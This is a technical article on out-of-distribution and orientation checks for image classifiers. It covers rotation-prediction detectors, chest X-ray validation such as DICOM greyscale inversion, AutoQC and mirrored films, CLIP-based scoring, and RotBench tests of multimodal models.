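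Chen and colleagues found that features trained on ten classes vary in only about nine independent directions. The rotation task adds about three more, which leaves unknown objects more room to differ from known ones. Rotated copies also make the features of known objects more compact. When the copies passed through the network without a rotation loss, they affected only the running averages it uses to rescale its features, yet the AUROC reached 94.9%. Predicting one-pixel shifts instead of rotations gave only 91.8%.

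### A known object that arrives sideways

None of these tests includes a known object that arrives sideways, but we can infer from the method what should happen. Suppose a photograph of a dog is already turned by 90°. The program adds turns of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, so the network receives the dog at 90°, 180°, 270° and 0°. If the rotation output works well, it gives those angles, and the detector counts all four as wrong because they don't match the turns the program added.

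| Turn added by the program | Answer for an upright dog | Answer for a dog that arrives at 90° | Possible answer for an unknown object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 90° | 90° |
| 90° | 90° | 180° | 90° |
| 180° | 180° | 270° | 0° |
| 270° | 270° | 0° | 270° |

If the network gives each of its answers a probability of 0.97 and each alternative 0.01, the sideways dog has a rotation loss of 4.61, compared with 1.39 for an object whose orientation the network cannot judge. The detector is then more likely to reject a sideways dog than to reject many unknown objects.

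The errors have a pattern, however. Every answer for the sideways dog is 90° more than the added turn, and this constant offset reveals how far the photograph was turned when it arrived. A program can calculate the loss for each possible offset s,

L(s) = ¼ × Σ_r −ln q(r + s | R_r(x)),

where angles start again from 0° at 360°. It then picks the offset with the lowest loss and turns the picture back by that amount. For the dog, L(90°) is only 0.03. The scattered answers for the unknown object don't fit any offset. The calculation reuses the 16 probabilities the network has already produced, so it adds almost no computation.

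This is a deduction that no published experiment seems to have tested. Trying all the offsets also makes chance agreement more likely. Four random answers share some offset in 1 case out of 64, but all match the added turns in only 1 out of 256. An unknown object with an obvious top, such as a horse shown to a classifier for cats and dogs, may also produce a constant offset. The offset shows which way up the picture is, so the program still needs an OOD score for the corrected picture to judge whether the object is known.

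The closest published method may be *RECON* (2025), which estimates a picture's orientation, scores how unusual that orientation is compared with the training data, and rotates the picture to a more typical one. It learns to do this without class labels. As a correction step, it was competitive with Mondal and colleagues' canonicaliser on handwritten digits and better on pictures of clothing. Its score detects unusual poses rather than unknown objects.

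### Detectors tested on turned objects

Khazaie, Wong and Sabokrou (2022), in *Towards Realistic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested four other detectors with aeroplanes from CIFAR-10 as the only normal class. They then added aeroplanes turned by 90° to the normal test pictures, so a good detector had to accept them.

| Detector | AUROC, upright aeroplanes | AUROC, turned aeroplanes added |
|---|---|---|
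| DN2, distance to the nearest normal picture | 83.1% | 66.3% |
| CSI, which learns to separate normal pictures from altered copies | 89.8% | 52.1% |
| PANDA, which adapts pre-trained features | 87.5% | 76.0% |
| FITYMI, which trains on generated near-normal pictures | 99.2% | 94.6% |

The drop for CSI is larger than it looks. If the test contained equal numbers of upright and turned aeroplanes, as the researchers' definition implies, the AUROC for the turned ones alone was only about 14%, meaning that CSI usually ranked other objects as more normal than a turned aeroplane. This fits the deduction about the sideways dog, although CSI uses a different score and the experiment covers only one class and one angle.

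Khazaie and colleagues attribute such failures to features that change too much when a picture is rotated. To correct this, they divide each feature vector by its length before measuring the distance to the nearest normal picture. They tested this method on all ten CIFAR-10 classes with quarter turns, flips, crops and colour changes. The average AUROC rose from 80.2% to 93.0% for one vision transformer but only from 93.9% to 94.2% for a larger one.

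### The conflict with rotation augmentation

Rotation augmentation trains a classifier to give the same answer for every rotation of an image, while a rotation output has to give a different answer for each. If the shared features became identical for all four rotations, the rotation output could do no better than assign each one a probability of 25%. Every image would then have a loss of 1.39, and there would be no constant offset to find.

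The conflict is less severe if the features keep the orientation and only the class output ignores it. An engineer can train the class output on rotated copies with their usual labels, and the rotation output on the same copies with the rotations as labels. A separate rotation network avoids the conflict but takes more computation. It can also work directly from the pixels, which may help. Lindner and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they trained a score for correcting transformed images on features from later layers. They suggest that those layers lose information the correction needs.

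Mohseni, Vahdat and Yadawa (2021), in *Shifting Transformation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a network with shared features and separate outputs. Their method can use seven changes: rotation, shifts, noise, blur, sharpening, colour distortion and blanking out part of the picture. For each change, one output learns to identify the version of the picture, and another learns to name the class despite the change. Training minimises the ordinary classification loss plus the weighted losses of these extra outputs.

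The best changes depend on the training pictures. Rotation was the most effective on CIFAR-10 and the 30 ImageNet classes but among the least effective on CIFAR-100, where sharpening and colour distortion did better. The method therefore searches the 128 possible sets of changes for one that gives a low classification loss on held-out normal pictures, then adjusts the weight of each change. This requires no abnormal pictures. Its average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 95.7%, compared with 94.1% for the method of Hendrycks and colleagues and 94.4% for the best version of CSI.

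When class labels are available, Mohseni and colleagues calculate the final score from the class outputs alone. Colour training therefore improves the features, but the detector doesn't identify changes to a picture's colours. To detect a swap of red and blue, an engineer would have to train an output on pictures with those colours swapped and use that output at test time.

### Symmetrical objects

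Rotation prediction may also fail on symmetrical objects, as the survey *Visual Anomaly Detection for Images* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) points out. For a plain round plate seen from above, the rotation loss can't fall below 1.39 on average, even if the network has seen thousands of plates. A playing card looks the same after a half turn, so the network can at best split its probability between two answers. The loss is then about 0.69, and two offsets fit equally well.

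An engineer can find such classes by averaging the rotation loss for each class over upright validation pictures. If the loss is high for plates and low for dogs, a single threshold will reject too many plates.

### TASTE and lost accuracy

A rotation output responds when an image is rotated, even if the rotation doesn't affect the classifier's answer. The classifier's confidence can also be misleading. *Ramifications of Approximate Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) describes a classifier that labelled a dog correctly when the image was rotated by up to 30°, but called it a cat at 40° and a car at 80°, both with very high confidence.

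Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, propose a score that responds to changes in a picture only as far as they matter to the classifier. It compares two directions in the space of pixel values. The gradient ∇f is the direction that most quickly raises the probability f of the class the classifier has chosen. A diffusion model, the kind of network used in image generators, estimates the direction s that would make the picture more like the training pictures. The score is

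T(x) = Δf(x) + s(x) · ∇f(x),

minus its average over training pictures. The term Δf measures how the gradient itself changes around the picture. The product is zero when the two directions are at right angles. For a picture with two pixels and a gradient of (1, −1), s = (2, 2) gives 0, while s = (2, −2) gives 4, although both arrows are equally long.

The researchers tested this on handwritten digits, which they shifted across a larger canvas or rotated by angles from −90° to 72° in steps of 18°. Shifts barely changed the accuracy or the score. Rotations lowered the accuracy, and the score rose as accuracy fell. Scores that measure only how probable a picture is did not distinguish the harmless shifts from the harmful rotations. In this test, TASTE tracked lost accuracy rather than any difference from the training images, but each result is an average over a whole test set.

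The results for single pictures are less clear. The table covers rotated and shifted CIFAR-10 pictures from a standard collection of altered images. The middle column gives the false-positive rate (lower is better) at a true-positive rate of 95%. ODIN is an older method that slightly alters each picture before measuring confidence.

| Score | AUROC, rotated | False-positive rate, rotated | AUROC, shifted |
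|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 73.5% | 84.6% | 68.8% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 70.1% | 87.9% | 65.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | 68.4% | 89.2% | 63.9% |
| TASTE | 68.2% | 73.1% | 63.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 61.1% | 94.8% | 57.6% |
| ODIN | 59.8% | 91.8% | 63.0% |

TASTE has the lowest false-positive rate for rotated pictures but only the fourth-best AUROC. It flags shifted pictures almost as readily as rotated ones. The results don't include the classifier's accuracy on each kind of picture, so we can't tell whether the flagged pictures were the ones it got wrong. Kozyra and Reinert acknowledge that their guarantees for averages don't ensure reliable detection of individual pictures.

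A detector also scores higher on this test if it rejects a rotated picture of a known object, whereas on the test by Khazaie and colleagues it scores higher if it accepts one. Energy's lead in the table would therefore count against it on their test.

TASTE needs access to the classifier's gradients and takes about 122 milliseconds per ImageNet picture on a data-centre graphics processor, compared with 6 milliseconds for the energy score. Its running time and the evidence are both reasons to use it on batches. An operator could average the score over a sample of recent uploads to check whether a change in the pictures is likely to be reducing the classifier's accuracy, without labelling any of them.

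## Chest X-rays: checks for a classifier with a narrow purpose

A detector for everyday photographs has to work without a clear definition of a normal picture, but a hospital that runs a classifier for chest X-rays can write one: an adult chest, upright, seen from one of a few directions, with bones light and air dark. Software can then check each of these properties separately, so staff can see from a failed check what is wrong with the picture.

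### What counts as a valid chest X-ray

*Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) lists seven ways a medical image can differ from the training data. The table applies them to a hypothetical classifier that detects pneumonia in adults.

| Factor | Valid input | Invalid input |
|---|---|---|
| Type of imaging | X-ray | CT scan |
| Body area | Chest, with both lungs complete | Abdomen |
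| View | From the front or back | From the side |
| Image quality | Sharp, with normal exposure | Blurred or overexposed |
| Equipment settings and processing | Like those in the training data | A new manufacturer's contrast processing |
| Condition shown | Healthy lungs or pneumonia | A disease outside the classes |
| Patients | Adults | Children |

Software can check all of these except the medical condition before the classifier runs. A lung tumour can appear in an X-ray that is valid in every other respect, so detecting it takes an OOD score or a radiologist.

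The view used for a chest X-ray can affect a classifier's results. In a posteroanterior (PA) view, the X-rays pass through the patient from back to front. In an anteroposterior (AP) view, which hospitals use for patients who cannot stand, they pass from front to back, and the heart looks larger. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* compared the two views in 112,104 X-rays. The odds of a recorded consolidation, an area where fluid or other material fills the lung, were more than three times as high in AP views, even after adjustment for age and sex. This may be partly because sicker patients get AP views. A classifier can therefore learn to treat the view as a sign of disease, and good results on PA views don't show that it works on AP views.

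### MONOCHROME1, MONOCHROME2 and accidental negatives

Hospitals store X-rays in DICOM, a standard format that combines the pixels with fields describing the patient and the picture. One field, Photometric Interpretation, gives the greyscale convention. According to DICOM's *Information Object Definitions* (2026), the lowest pixel value should appear white if the field is MONOCHROME1 and black if it is MONOCHROME2. As Philips Labs' *General Purpose X-ray* explains, dense tissue such as bone therefore has low values under MONOCHROME1 and high values under MONOCHROME2, which seems to be the more common convention.

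Suppose a MONOCHROME1 file has values from 0 to 4,095, with bone at 600 and lung at 3,500. A program that ignores the field and shows low values as black will make the bones dark and the lungs light, which is a negative. The correction that Philips Labs gives is

v′ = v_max − v,

where v_max is the highest value in the picture. Bone becomes 3,495 and lung 595. If the highest value in another picture is only 3,900, the same tissues become 3,300 and 400. This shift disappears if the program then stretches every picture to the full range. If it uses a fixed scale, it should subtract from the highest possible value, 4,095.

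The program should adjust the contrast before inverting the image, because DICOM defines the convention for the values that remain after any contrast adjustment. If it saves the inverted image, it also has to change the field to MONOCHROME2. Otherwise the next program will invert the image again, just as a leftover Exif tag makes software rotate a photograph twice.

*Bad interpretation of photometric interpretation "MONOCHROME1"* (Jodogne, 2020) reports that even Orthanc, a server built for DICOM files, treated the values MONOCHROME1 and MONOCHROME2 as synonyms until a correction in 2017. The report includes two sample files whose backgrounds have high stored values. The background should appear black in the first, a MONOCHROME1 chest X-ray, but white in the second, a MONOCHROME2 picture. A rule that inverted every picture with high background values would therefore wrongly invert the second.

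A program can compare the field with other information in the file. In digital X-ray files, the 2024 edition of DICOM's *Information Object Definitions* pairs MONOCHROME1 with a display setting called INVERSE, so a file with only one of the two needs attention. The program can also check the pixels, because the spine should look lighter than the lungs beside it. This check is useful even if the metadata are consistent. Radiologists sometimes invert an X-ray because earlier studies found that this helped them spot small lumps in the lung, according to *Comparison of Gray-scale Inversion to Improve Detection of Pulmonary Nodules* (2023). If someone saves the inverted version as a new picture, the classifier may receive a negative from a valid file.

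### Fields that people fill in

Imaging software usually writes the greyscale field, but staff type or select many of the others. In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) looked for the view in the description field of 22,274 X-rays and found it in only 56.5%. In 2.9% of those, the description would have led a program to label a side view as a frontal one.

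Body-part labels can be wrong. For *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* (Mitsuyama, Takita and colleagues, 2025), two radiologists reviewed labels from two institutions and changed 3.9% of the body-part labels at one and 12.8% at the other. They also changed 3.3% of the chest X-ray view labels at the first institution. A filter that relied on uncorrected body-part labels would reject valid chest X-rays and let through X-rays of other body parts.

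DICOM has display instructions for rotating an image clockwise by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° and then, if required, flipping it horizontally. These cover the same eight orientations as the Exif tag, and a program should carry them out. Separate fields record how the equipment has already rotated or flipped the stored pixels relative to the detector. A program should not act on these, because it would undo a correct rotation.

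### The AutoQC pipeline

Selby and colleagues built AutoQC, a free program that checks and standardises chest X-rays before researchers use them to train a classifier. Their data came from 39 centres in seven countries. They used two large collections, from the United Kingdom and the Valencia region of Spain, to develop the program, and three others for external tests. They kept one randomly chosen X-ray per patient, which left 21,862 images. A trainee radiologist labelled these under the supervision of a specialist with 15 years of experience.

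AutoQC has four stages, each of which prepares the picture for the next and marks unsuitable X-rays. The first adjusts contrast by using a look-up table to replace each stored value, which reduced the differences between X-rays from different manufacturers' equipment. The second stage finds and corrects inverted greyscale, according to *Enhancing chest radiograph quality control with automation*, a trade-press account of the pipeline.

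AutoQC then removes lettering and other marks by inpainting, which fills the area to match its surroundings. It removed all marks from 88.5% of the X-rays, and another 8.9% had no marks. It removed only some of the marks from 2.3% and failed to remove any from 0.4%. In 0.47%, it mistook jewellery or metal on clothing for lettering and painted over part of the lungs. That is a small loss for a training set, but in a clinic about 1 patient in 200 would have an X-ray with invented lung tissue.

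The researchers remove text from the X-rays because classifiers can use it as a shortcut. They trained one network to recognise frontal views from the original X-rays and others from X-rays without text. The first network became significantly less accurate when they removed the text from the test images, while the others did well with or without it. A checker can appear to recognise anatomy while partly relying on letters at the edge of the film.

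In the next step, AutoQC cropped 57.2% of 7,556 X-rays, and the researchers found no case in which it removed something it should have kept. It also checks the ratio of the image's sides. The best limits on the development data were 0.85 and 1.48, so a strip with sides of 3 to 1 would fail.

The pipeline also detects side views, wrongly rotated images and pacemakers, and it can turn an image upright. According to the trade-press account, it detects side views and wrong orientation with high sensitivity and specificity. Its score for general image quality was much less reliable. It correctly passed 96.7% of good X-rays but caught only 34.0% of poor ones, mainly because it failed to detect scratches and missing pixels. When the researchers excluded X-rays with those defects, it caught all the remaining poor ones, such as blurred or low-contrast images.

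The user decides whether AutoQC excludes the X-rays it flags or sends them to a person. AutoQC also produces an interactive report that compares its findings with the DICOM fields, so a radiologist can concentrate on the disagreements. Processing took about 17 seconds per X-ray with 100 processors and a graphics processor, which is more suitable for preparing a dataset than for a busy clinic with one workstation. All the data date from the COVID-19 pandemic, and Selby and colleagues recommend testing AutoQC further on other collections.

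### Recognising body part, view and rotation

Mitsuyama and colleagues trained two networks for checks that AutoQC covers only in part. The first assigns an X-ray to one of seven categories: head, neck, chest, incomplete chest (part of a lung is cut off), abdomen, pelvis, and arms or legs. They developed it with 297,846 X-rays from one institution. It correctly classified 98.5% of 91,490 X-rays from another institution and 98.6% of 40,005 arm and hand X-rays from a public collection.

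When the network only had to decide whether an X-ray belonged in the "chest" category, it was 99.8% accurate at the second institution. It was also 99.8% accurate for incomplete chests, but this figure is less impressive because only 655 of the 91,490 X-rays were in that category. An accuracy of 99.8% means about 180 errors. If most of those errors were missed incomplete chests, the network would have missed about a quarter of them.

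The second network has two outputs, one for the view (AP, PA or side) and one for the rotation (upright, upside down, or turned left or right). The researchers trained it on CheXpert and PadChest, two public collections from the United States and Spain with 376,218 usable X-rays between them, and rotated the images so that the four positions were equally common. On 87,510 X-rays from another institution, the network identified the view in 98.5% of cases and the rotation in more than 99.9% (the paper's discussion gives 99.3%). Both networks use images only 256 pixels across, so the rough layout of the body seems to be enough for their tasks.

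The first network sometimes labelled a chest X-ray "abdomen" if it included the upper abdomen. The second sometimes mistook PA views of patients with large hearts for AP views, and AP views of patients with small hearts for PA views. It also mistook some PA views of patients with a strongly curved spine for side views. If a hospital used this network to reject X-rays automatically, it would more often reject those of patients with unusual anatomy, including some of the patients who most need the classifier's help.

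Mitsuyama and colleagues propose a milder use. Their web programs compare the network's answer with the label in the file and warn the user if they differ. A person then looks at the X-ray and corrects the label if necessary.

### What software can correct on its own

A correction is safe to automate if it loses no information and there is strong evidence that the image needs it. Inverting the greyscale of a MONOCHROME1 file meets both conditions. Rotating an image by 90 degrees also loses no information, but the evidence that it needs rotating comes from a network that can be wrong.

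Suppose 10 of 10,000 X-rays arrive in the wrong position, and the network misjudges 0.1% of the upright ones. It would correct about 10 X-rays and wrongly turn about 10 others. With an error rate of 0.7%, it would wrongly turn about 70. If a person had to confirm each turn, they would check about 20 X-rays in the first case and 80 in the second, which is little work for a set of 10,000. The hospital could reduce that work further by automating only the turns for which the network is extremely confident.

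A chest X-ray classifier should not run on pictures that cut off part of the lung or show the abdomen instead of the chest, because no correction can supply the missing anatomy. *Designing a computer-assisted diagnosis system for cardiomegaly detection and radiology report generation* describes a research system that looks for enlarged hearts. Two ResNet-50 networks first flag unsuitable X-rays so that the system doesn't analyse them.

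| Problem | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| MONOCHROME1, with consistent metadata | Invert the greyscale automatically |
| Empty border | Crop automatically and keep the original |
| Wrong rotation | Turn automatically if confidence is very high, otherwise ask a person |
| Label and picture disagree | Ask a person |
| Side view, but the classifier needs a frontal one | Stop, or use a classifier for side views |
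| Wrong body part | Stop and look for the right picture |
| Lung cut off, blur or bad exposure | Stop and let a radiographer decide whether to repeat the X-ray |
| Possible mirror image | Stop and compare with earlier pictures |

### Mirrored X-rays

A sideways chest X-ray is obvious, but a mirrored one looks like a correctly oriented X-ray of a different patient. The heart usually points to the patient's left, which appears on the right of the screen. In a mirrored X-ray it points the other way, as it does in the few people whose heart is on the right side of the chest.

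A chest X-ray can end up with left and right swapped when a patient cannot stand. Staff then take the X-ray from the front instead of the back and have to flip the image, as Okada (2025) explains in *A Study on the Development of a System for Preventing Left-Right Reversal*. The swap happens if they flip it wrongly and nobody notices.

Molina, Ojeda and colleagues (2024), in *Chest tube in the wrong place*, describe a 55-year-old man with a gunshot wound on the left side of his chest. His X-ray was mirrored and had the wrong side label, so the doctors put a drainage tube into the right side. They then noticed the mistake and put a second tube into the left, and the patient recovered.

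A classifier may not flag a mirrored X-ray. If engineers trained it on mirrored copies, a common form of augmentation, it has learned to ignore the difference between an X-ray and its mirror image. It may correctly report a collapsed lung while any marking on the picture indicates the wrong side of the patient's body.

Software should check the letter L or R on the film before a program such as AutoQC paints over it. But the letter can be wrong too. In *Spurious dextrocardia*, a case on the online radiology reference Radiopaedia, staff saved an X-ray back to front and then put the marker on the wrong side. The heart therefore appeared to be on the right, even when checked against the marker, and only earlier X-rays showed that it was on the left.

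Software also should not automatically flip every X-ray that shows the heart on the right, because some patients' hearts are on that side. Suppose that among 100,000 X-rays, 100 are mirrored and 10 show such patients. Automatic flipping would fix the 100 mirrored images but also reverse the 10 that were already correct. A person could review all 110 in little time.

Even that would miss the case that Knipe (2014) describes in *Situs inversus on flipped and incorrectly labelled chest x-ray*. A 30-year-old woman had situs inversus, in which the organs are the mirror image of the usual arrangement. Her X-ray was also mirrored, and the letter R marked her left side, so the heart and the letter both appeared in their usual places on the screen. An X-ray from nine months earlier showed the true arrangement, so a check for mirroring needs access to the patient's previous X-rays.

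Mirroring can be harmless where the two sides of the body match, and a left shoulder is close to a mirror image of a right one. *AI-Assisted Detection of Supraspinatus Tendon Pathologies Using a Hierarchical Deep Learning Model* describes a system for shoulder scans that flips every left shoulder, 406 of 1,192 in its data, so that the classifier sees only right ones. The side recorded in the DICOM fields was sometimes missing or wrong, so a separate network determines it from the scan. The same reasoning does not apply to chest X-rays, because the two halves of a chest contain different organs.

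### The cost of refusing an X-ray

Repeating a refused X-ray takes time and exposes the patient to more radiation. Chen, Chou and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Automated Quality Assurance* that staff already reject about 9% of digital X-rays for bad positioning, exposure or technical faults. The researchers built a checker for X-rays of the lower spine that locates the bones, measures features such as position, brightness and rotation, and uses them to sort the pictures into "qualified" and "unqualified".

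On front views, the checker found 93% of the unqualified pictures but accepted only 73% of the qualified ones. On side views, it found 73% of the unqualified pictures and accepted 94% of the qualified ones. Half the pictures in the researchers' dataset were unqualified, far more than in ordinary work. If 9% of pictures were unqualified, the results for 1,000 X-rays would be roughly as follows.

| View | Bad pictures refused | Bad pictures missed | Good pictures refused |
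|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 84 | 6 | 244 |
| Side | 65 | 25 | 53 |

About three quarters of the refused front views would be good pictures. If each refusal led to a new X-ray, 244 in 1,000 patients would receive unnecessary radiation. If a refusal only prompted the radiographer to look at the picture before the patient left the room, the same error rate might be acceptable.

In a well-known example of refusals in clinical use, clinics in Thailand used Google's software to screen for diabetic eye disease. Emma Beede and colleagues reported in 2020 that the software refused 393 of 1,838 photographs (21%) in the first six months because their quality was too low. Many clinics had no room they could darken properly for the camera. Nurses could read some of the refused photographs themselves, but a refusal could still mean the patient had to travel to a specialist on another day.

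Regulators also expect manufacturers to define valid inputs. In the United States, section 892.2080 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers software that flags urgent scans for a radiologist. The labelling must describe compatible imaging equipment, imaging protocols, requirements for input images, and situations in which the software may fail, such as when image quality is poor. The section doesn't prescribe a particular automatic check, so the manufacturer has to decide which requirements to enforce in software and which to leave to hospital staff.

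## Classifiers that meet any image from the web

A general-purpose classifier is meant to label images of any subject from any source, so pencil drawings, scanned receipts, film negatives and satellite pictures are all valid inputs. An operator who accepts uploads from anyone can't list the properties of a valid image, as a hospital can for chest X-rays. An unusual appearance is therefore weak evidence of a problem.

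### Pictures without a normal form

Limits on file type and size work as well here as anywhere else, but checks that assume images have a particular look fail. In a chest X-ray, dark bones beside light lungs mean that the software has misread the file. On the web, the same reversal may come from someone who has scanned a film negative to sell it, and a program that inverted the scan would remove what the seller wants to show. A designer may also turn a portrait upside down on purpose.

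Some pictures, such as an aerial view of a field or a close-up of gravel, have no correct upright position, and researchers usually leave them out of orientation tests. The smaller of the two collections in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation* avoids aerial and abstract scenes, so results on it don't apply to such images. If 10% of 100,000 uploads have no upright position, and an orientation check picks 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° at random for each, it will turn about 7,500 of them. The classifier may still label a turned field correctly, but a user who gets back a turned satellite picture will notice.

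Web pictures have often lost their Exif data too, and the data that survive can be wrong. In *Which Way Is Up?*, Shi and Gong (2026) studied how sideways photographs affect networks that reconstruct 3D scenes. In one archive of holiday photographs, 40 of the 155 pictures that image viewers display as portraits were upright only because of their orientation tag. Among 812 holiday photographs, one was already upright but had a tag that would turn it on its side. Another collection had 34 sideways photographs, all tagged as upright in the camera's original files.

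### How CLIP classifies with a list of words

ResNet-50 has a fixed list of 1,000 classes, so it is poorly suited to pictures that could show anything. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, lets the operator write the list. It has one network that turns pictures into vectors and another that does the same for text. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. Training adjusted the networks so that each picture's vector pointed in nearly the same direction as its own caption's vector, and in a different direction from those of the other captions in the batch.

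To classify a picture, a program puts each label into a short sentence, such as "a photo of a dog", and computes a vector t_k for it. It then compares these with the picture's vector v:

s_k = (v · t_k) / (‖v‖ × ‖t_k‖).

The classifier computes the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and each label's vector, then chooses the label with the largest value. This method is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training pictures for the labels.

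Maximum concept matching (MCM), which Ming and colleagues proposed in 2022, turns the same similarities into an OOD score:

S(x) = max over k of exp(s_k/τ) / (exp(s_1/τ) + … + exp(s_K/τ)).

The score is the maximum softmax probability, computed from similarities instead of logits. The temperature τ sets how sensitive the score is to small differences between the similarities. The table uses invented similarities and a τ of 0.01, roughly the value CLIP learned in training.

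| Picture | Labels supplied | Similarities | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | dog, cat, seal | 0.29, 0.22, 0.21 | dog | 0.999 |
| Aeroplane | dog, cat, seal | 0.19, 0.18, 0.18 | dog | 0.58 |
| Aeroplane | dog, cat, seal, aeroplane | 0.19, 0.18, 0.18, 0.30 | aeroplane | above 0.999 |
| Dog | dog, puppy, cat, seal | 0.29, 0.29, 0.22, 0.21 | dog or puppy | 0.50 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the aeroplane is unknown under the first list and known under the second, although the picture and its vector are the same. For this kind of classifier, "unknown" means "not on the list supplied with this request". In the last row, adding a near-synonym splits the probability between two labels, so the detector rejects an ordinary photograph of a dog.

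The threshold also depends on the number of labels. With MCM's default τ of 1, the first two pictures score 0.350 and 0.336, just above 1/3, the lowest possible score for three labels. With 1,000 labels the lowest possible score is 0.001, so a threshold chosen for the short list would reject every picture. An operator who lets users write their own labels can't set one threshold in advance.

### Varying class and appearance separately

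In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), Noda, Miyai and colleagues split ImageNet itself into known and unknown classes to stop detectors from relying on a collection's style, as ViM and ASH may have done on OpenImage-O. They sorted its 1,000 classes into 558 groups of close relatives and divided each group between known and unknown. For example, the dalmatian became a known class and the Great Pyrenees, another dog, an unknown one. The resulting benchmark, ImageNet-X, has 500 known and 500 unknown classes, with 25,000 pictures in each set.

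ImageNet-FS-X then varies the appearance of both known and unknown classes by adding newly collected photographs, artistic renditions and corrupted pictures of each. A good detector has to accept a painting of a dalmatian and reject a painting of a Great Pyrenees. In the ImageNet-OOD experiments by Yang and colleagues, only the known classes appeared in an unfamiliar style, so a detector that reacted to style fell below chance. In ImageNet-FS-X, reacting to style mostly adds noise, because it affects both groups. This is closer to what a web service receives, since people also upload drawings of things outside the known classes.

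The researchers tested nine detectors based on CLIP. MCM uses only the names of the known classes, while NegLabel, EOE and CLIPN also use labels or prompts for unknown things. NegPrompt learns its prompts for unknown things from 16 images per class. The table gives the AUROC for these five detectors. Its first column covers unknown objects from other collections, and its last covers satellite images of buildings and land.

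| Detector | Other collections | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X | Satellite pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.5% | 74.3% | 68.8% | 52.8% |
| NegLabel | 94.8% | 72.2% | 68.5% | 53.7% |
| EOE | 93.1% | 77.1% | 71.8% | 55.5% |
| CLIPN | 93.8% | 77.1% | 69.8% | 55.9% |
| NegPrompt | 92.7% | 81.0% | 75.1% | 56.3% |

Close relatives of the known classes are much harder to reject than objects from another collection, and they change how the detectors rank. NegLabel was the best of the nine detectors on the easy test but came below MCM on ImageNet-X. Varying the appearance as well lowered every detector's score by 3.7 to 7.3 points but barely changed their order. Noda and colleagues found that detectors trained on example pictures lost more, which they attribute to the style of those examples. The difference is small, though, with an average loss of 5.9 points against 5.3 for the zero-shot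 detectors.

On satellite pictures, no detector did much better than chance, and CLIP's accuracy in classifying 31 types of site was only 20% to 23%. On photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, MCM's AUROC was 76.4%, but CLIP named the right class in only 8% to 15% of pictures of known classes. A detector can thus be right to accept a picture that CLIP will probably mislabel. Tuning the prompts with CoOp on 16 pictures per class raised accuracy to about 41% but lowered the AUROC to 71.4%.

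### Five kinds of unexpected input

Unknown objects are only one kind of unexpected input from the web. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) introduces BROAD, a benchmark with twelve datasets of five kinds: new classes, deliberate attacks on individual pixels, computer-generated pictures, heavy corruptions such as blur and snow, and photographs that show two known objects. The table gives the AUROC of several scores for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet.

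| Score | New classes | Attacks | Generated | Corrupted | Two objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 90.6% | 58.5% | 64.8% | 78.6% | 71.9% | 72.9% |
| ViM | 95.8% | 56.9% | 61.0% | 79.8% | 68.5% | 72.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance, all layers | 89.2% | 85.6% | 72.5% | 95.6% | 26.1% | 73.8% |
| Combined score | 95.0% | 82.7% | 78.5% | 92.8% | 73.3% | 84.4% |

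ViM is excellent at detecting new classes but hardly better than chance at detecting attacks. The Mahalanobis distance, averaged over all the network's layers, detects attacks well but usually ranks a picture with two known objects as more normal than an ordinary photograph.

To build their own combined score, the researchers compute several scores for normal pictures and fit a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped distributions, to the results. The mixture's density at a new picture's scores indicates how usual that combination is. For example, if normal pictures with a high maximum logit nearly always have a small Mahalanobis distance, a picture with a high logit and a large distance would look suspicious, even if neither value is extreme alone. The method needs no abnormal examples, but its advantage depends on the network. With ResNet-50, the best combination averaged 73.9%, only 2 points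 more than the best single score.

The results in the table treat every corrupted picture as one to reject, but a photograph taken in heavy snow is a legitimate upload to a web service. Pictures that contain two known objects matter more than corrupted ones. Guille-Escuret and colleagues give the example of a system that looks for dangerous objects and passes a picture of a knife and a hat because it labels the picture "hat". A general-purpose classifier can avoid this by returning several labels instead of rejecting the picture. BROAD has no rotated or colour-shifted pictures.

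### Four orientations in RotBench

Many services now send uploads to a multimodal model, a language model that also accepts pictures. Such a model can describe almost any subject. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested whether it can also tell which way up a picture is. They used 350 pictures, divided into sets of 300 and 50. They rotated each picture anticlockwise by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° and asked the model to choose among the four angles.

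A first annotator discarded pictures that look much the same in every orientation, such as a simple tabletop seen from above, and three other people judged the doubtful ones. The small set consists of the doubtful pictures that passed, so it is the harder of the two. The table gives the model's accuracy when it answered without written reasoning.

| Who answered | Set | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
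| GPT-4o | large | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | small | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5 | small | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| o3 | small | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | small | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| People | small | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The human scores are slightly too high, because the researchers dropped any picture that at least two of the three people got wrong. The gap is still very large for the two sideways positions.

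GPT-4o's score of 0.69 at 90° reflects a preference for one direction rather than an ability to recognise that position well. If a model notices that a picture is on its side but guesses the direction, its scores at 90° and 270° add up to 1, whichever direction it prefers. GPT-4o's add up to 0.88 on the large set, and the other three models' add up to between 0.90 and 1.00, so none of the four did better than a model that guesses the direction. Niu and colleagues confirmed GPT-4o's preference by asking only for the direction of the turn. It answered "anticlockwise" for more than 80% of the pictures, whichever way they had been turned.

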